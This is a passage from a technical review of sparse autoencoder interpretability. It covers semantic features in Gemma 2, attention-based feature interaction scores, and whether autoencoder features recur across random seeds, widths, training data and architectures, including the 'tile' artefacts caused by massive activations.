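| Decoder direction with an attention head's query weights | What a token looks for in the next layer when the feature is active |
| Decoder direction with a head's key weights | How much attention a token attracts in the next layer when the feature is active |

In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, for example, one feature promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "refrigeration". Another promotes "your" and its equivalents in several languages.

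Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B passed all three tests for promoted tokens. These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median for one layer. Half the features in that layer therefore pass each test, so the share that passes all three would be 12.5% if the tests were independent and 50% if the same features passed every test. With different cutoffs, the average for the 9B model ranged from 10% to 50%.

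The pattern across layers is more informative because it hardly changed with different cutoffs. In Gemma 2, semantic features are common in early and late layers and rarer in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features tend to detect input tokens and late ones tend to promote output tokens. A feature can still be meaningful if it fails the tests. For example, a feature for legal text might fire very reliably while promoting a wide variety of words.

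Liu and Deng then used prompts to check these predictions by ablation. They paired each semantic feature with a non-semantic one that fired on the same token and had a decoder direction of similar length. They removed each in turn and measured the score of the token that the semantic feature promotes most. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. This comparison favours the semantic feature, since there is no reason for the other one to affect that token. The prompt also activated the semantic feature very strongly, while the other might have fired only weakly. The change in the whole output distribution is a fairer measure, and it was also much larger for the semantic features, but the mismatch in activation strength affects both measures.

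The attention calculations have the most direct bearing on co-activation. For features $i$ and $j$, Liu and Deng compute

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)}{\sqrt{m}},$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the head's query and key matrices and $m$ is the number of dimensions in the head. If feature $i$ has activation $a_i$ on one token and feature $j$ has activation $a_j$ on the same token or an earlier one, the pair adds about $a_i a_j s_{ij}$ to the score that determines how much the first token attends to the second. This ignores the model's normalisation and the autoencoder's error. If $s_{ij}$ is close to zero for every head, the two features can fire together on thousands of texts without directly interacting in the next layer's attention. They could still interact in that layer's MLP or in later layers, which this calculation doesn't cover.

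## Whether the findings belong to the model or to the autoencoder

A tester usually reads a feature's activations from one autoencoder. Retraining that autoencoder from different starting weights might not produce the same feature, and it might turn two features that fired together into one feature or three. A feature that passes its probe prompts, or a pair that co-activates, can therefore reflect the training run as well as the language model.

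Researchers can check a finding by repeating the test on a second autoencoder that differs only in its random seed (the number that fixes its starting weights), width, training data or architecture. Some differences in the results are predictable, since sensitivity falls and clusters of co-activating features shrink as width grows.

Public sets of autoencoders aren't always suitable for testing the effect of the seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every Gemma Scope autoencoder started from the same seed. Agreement between two of them may therefore come partly from their shared starting weights.

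### Matching features between autoencoders

The order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so feature 1085 in one run has no connection with feature 1085 in another. The tester has to find each feature's counterpart in the other run, usually by comparing decoder directions. Many studies require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Chance matches at this threshold are very unlikely. In a 768-dimensional space, the closest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature's direction would typically have a similarity of only about 0.14.

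The simplest method matches each feature to the most similar one in the second autoencoder, even if several features get the same match. The Hungarian algorithm instead gives every feature its own match and maximises the total similarity. Some of those matches will be poor, so the threshold is still needed. Paulo and Belrose run the algorithm twice, once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both runs give it the same match and both similarities reach 0.7.

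Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use an average instead of a threshold. For two autoencoders with $n$ features each, their score is

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)})\big|,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports an average, a share above 0.7 and the strict count side by side. This is sensible because an average of 0.8 can sound much more reassuring than a strict count of 50%, even for the same two autoencoders.

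Once the features are matched, the tester runs the same probe prompts through both autoencoders, or recounts co-activation on the same corpus. Groups are harder to match than single features. If each feature had a 42% chance of recurring, independently of the others, both members of a pair would recur 18% of the time, and all five members of a group about 1%.

### A different seed

The 42% comes from Paulo and Belrose's main experiment. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The shared fraction was 30% for an autoencoder with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of a typical autoencoder's features had no match in any of the other eight.

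A feature without a match in another autoencoder can still have a good label. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on a detection test. Its assigned partner in the other autoencoder had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. On average, though, features that recurred in more runs had higher detection scores.

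Song and colleagues are more optimistic. Their TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M had an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. The two results don't conflict, because Song and colleagues used half as many features, read a different part of the model and selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency. Similarity also depended strongly on how often features fired. It averaged 0.51 for features that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent group.

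The most detailed study trained 96 autoencoders. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used layer 7 of GPT-2 and a width of 16,384. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. They call a feature stable if it recurs in at least 95% of them and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. They also compared other architectures:

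| Autoencoder | L0 | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU features recur much more reliably, but a ReLU autoencoder explains less of the model's activity. Longer training helps, although in the TopK setting the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

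Because stable features fire more often, Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing random sets of them with removing four times as many unstable features. Removing the stable features still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, and "phrase" in 4% and 32%.

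They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Hardly any of the autoencoders' features were stable across seeds, yet labels for them could still score highly on detection. A feature can fire on a predictable set of tokens because each token has its own vector. Retraining the autoencoder with a new seed can expose this problem when a label test doesn't.

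### Different features in the same subspace

As with dense features, two autoencoders can lack matching features and still describe the same part of the model's activity. Suppose the first has three features pointing along perpendicular axes, and the second has three features with directions

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2).$$

The features in the second set are also perpendicular to one another and span the same three-dimensional space as the first. But the highest similarity between features from the two sets is 2/3, just under the threshold, so the shared fraction is zero.

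The same activity in the model can also produce different co-activation in the two autoencoders. A vector along the first axis activates one feature in the first autoencoder. In the second, its best non-negative reconstruction uses two features, each with an activation of 2/3, and leaves a ninth of the squared length unexplained. If most of the model's vectors lay along the axes, training would favour the first set of features, but if they filled the space more evenly, the starting weights could determine which set is learned.

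Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one autoencoder's unstable features captured a second autoencoder's unstable features almost as well as the second's own main directions did. In an artificial test with 32 dimensions, 80 of the true features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 recurred in nearly every run, while features for the other 20 had about a 25% chance of recurring.

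The real subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable features had an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they use) of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Stable features used about 80%, but there are about five times as many of them, which may explain part of the gap. The result shows that the unstable features as a whole occupy a similar region in every run, but not that a particular cluster of five co-activating features has a counterpart in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues also say that rotation within a shared subspace may not explain every unstable feature.

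### More training data

An autoencoder can perform well before its individual features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with references trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with little data, and several other scores, including those for automatically written labels, didn't improve consistently with more. The share of features that passed the strict matching rule kept rising. For Gemma 2 2B, it was:

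| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder's features would recur. At 5 million tokens, 67% of BatchTopK features already met the weaker criterion, that the encoder and decoder matchings give them the same partner. But such partners can mean different things. In one ReLU pair, the small-data feature responded to medical words, and its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

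The figures may overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the feature has the same index in both autoencoders, which would be extremely unlikely unless both had started from the same weights. Comparing two 500-million-token references with different seeds would show how much agreement is possible at that scale.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features as both amounts grow. The most doubtful condition is that every best solution to the training problem contains the same features. If several sets of directions reconstruct the model's activity equally well, as in the three-dimensional example, more data won't necessarily lead both autoencoders to the same set.

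### Massive activations

Massive activations are huge values in a few entries of the model's vectors that distort readings on the first token and a few others. Early MLP layers produce these values, which turn those tokens into attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan found that these values can make a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), account for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in a model's middle layers.

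One feature pointing along PC1 would be enough to represent it. But let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ any perpendicular direction. An autoencoder can rebuild a component $s\,v$ from two features instead:

$$s\,v = \frac{s}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v+u}{\sqrt2} + \frac{s}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{v-u}{\sqrt2}.$$

The $u$ parts cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for any choice of $u$, and different runs can produce features with different $u$. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. TopK doesn't penalize large activations, so it doesn't favor the single feature as long as the tiles fit within its limit. An L1 penalty favors the single feature because the two tile activations add up to about $1.41s$ instead of $s$.

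Removing one tile leaves $\tfrac{s}{2}v \pm \tfrac{s}{2}u$. The model receives a large amount of $u$ that was not in its original vector, so the tile appears very important. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In each of five models, an average of 43 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

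The first principal component (PC1) also makes reconstruction look better than it is. If PC1 accounts for a share $w_1$ of the total variance and the autoencoder reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share of the total. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

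Tiles are a particular problem for co-activation analysis. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in three of the models were at least slightly aligned with PC1. These features would look strongly related in a co-activation graph, although their shared role is to reconstruct one large component.

Delisle and Tan's main correction is to subtract the PC1 component before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing autoencoder, they recommend leaving out every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. This removes less than 4% of the active dictionary and brings that share to 77.5–96%.

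The correction doesn't solve the wider problem of seed dependence, since between 44% and 68% of features across the whole dictionary recurred across seeds with or without it. The autoencoders were trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, which may also have limited recurrence. The effect was absent in the two Gemma 2 models and weak in ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. Co-activation studies based on Gemma Scope are therefore probably less affected than those using TopK autoencoders on Qwen or GPT-2.

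### Two readings of the evidence

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that such a list exists. In their theory, every vector is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed set. A narrow autoencoder recovers mainly the most common atoms, and a wider one adds rarer ones. Autoencoders should therefore disagree mostly about the rare atoms.

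Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained autoencoders with widths of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features at a width of 4,096 had matches in all five wider autoencoders. Between 26% and 59% of features matched when they changed the training data at a width of 16,384. For principal components fitted to the same data, the median match rate was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similarity between the datasets alone doesn't explain the agreement.

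The evidence for common features is good under either reading, and the dispute is mainly about the rest. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared features falls as the autoencoder gets wider, but the number of shared features can still grow, since 30% of 131,000 features is about 39,000. Peng and colleagues haven't shown that the remaining features would become stable in a wide enough autoencoder. Their results also come from one vector per text, so they may not hold for the token-by-token activations that most probe prompts use.

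Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) suggest in *SharedSAE* that training a separate autoencoder for each model hides some structure the models have in common. They trained one dictionary on four different language models. Its features' activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of the best-matched features from separate autoencoders. However, the training rewards agreement across models, so this doesn't prove that the models would share those features without that reward.

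A feature that fails to recur may still describe part of the model correctly. The Supreme Court feature fired on the citations its label predicted. Gerasimov and colleagues built an autoencoder from features that recurred often. When they trained it further, some of those features drifted towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that such directions help with reconstruction.

Song and colleagues give an artificial example where an autoencoder had 160 features for 80 true ones. The match with the true features averaged 0.95, but the match between runs was 0.77. They conclude that different runs can find different, equally valid features. The scores support this less strongly than they seem to, because the first average covers only the best 80 features and the second covers all 160. Poor surplus features could lower the second score.

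### What this means for entangled concepts

If Peng and colleagues are right, a feature may fire on two concepts because the autoencoder is too narrow, not because the model entangles them. At a width of 4,096, one of their features fired on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. At 131,072, separate features covered these meanings. A tester should therefore look for the two concepts in a wider autoencoder before attributing the mixture to the model, although extra width won't separate concepts that always occur together in the training text.

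If the claim rests on two features that fire together, the subspace reading is the greater concern. Another training run might cover the same region with different features, so the number of co-activating features and how they pair up could be due to the random seed. It would then be better to compare groups of features than pairs. The tester could collect the features in a second autoencoder that fire on the same tokens as the first group, and measure how much of the first group's span they cover. Random groups of the same size and density would provide the baseline. If the spans overlap much more than the baseline, the shared region probably belongs to the model, though this wouldn't show that the model mixes the two concepts within it.

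Changing only the seed doesn't show whether a feature reflects the corpus. Every run on the earlier corpus of French court rulings might learn a feature for French legal text because French and law always occur together there. To detect this, the tester has to train the second autoencoder on text in which they occur separately.
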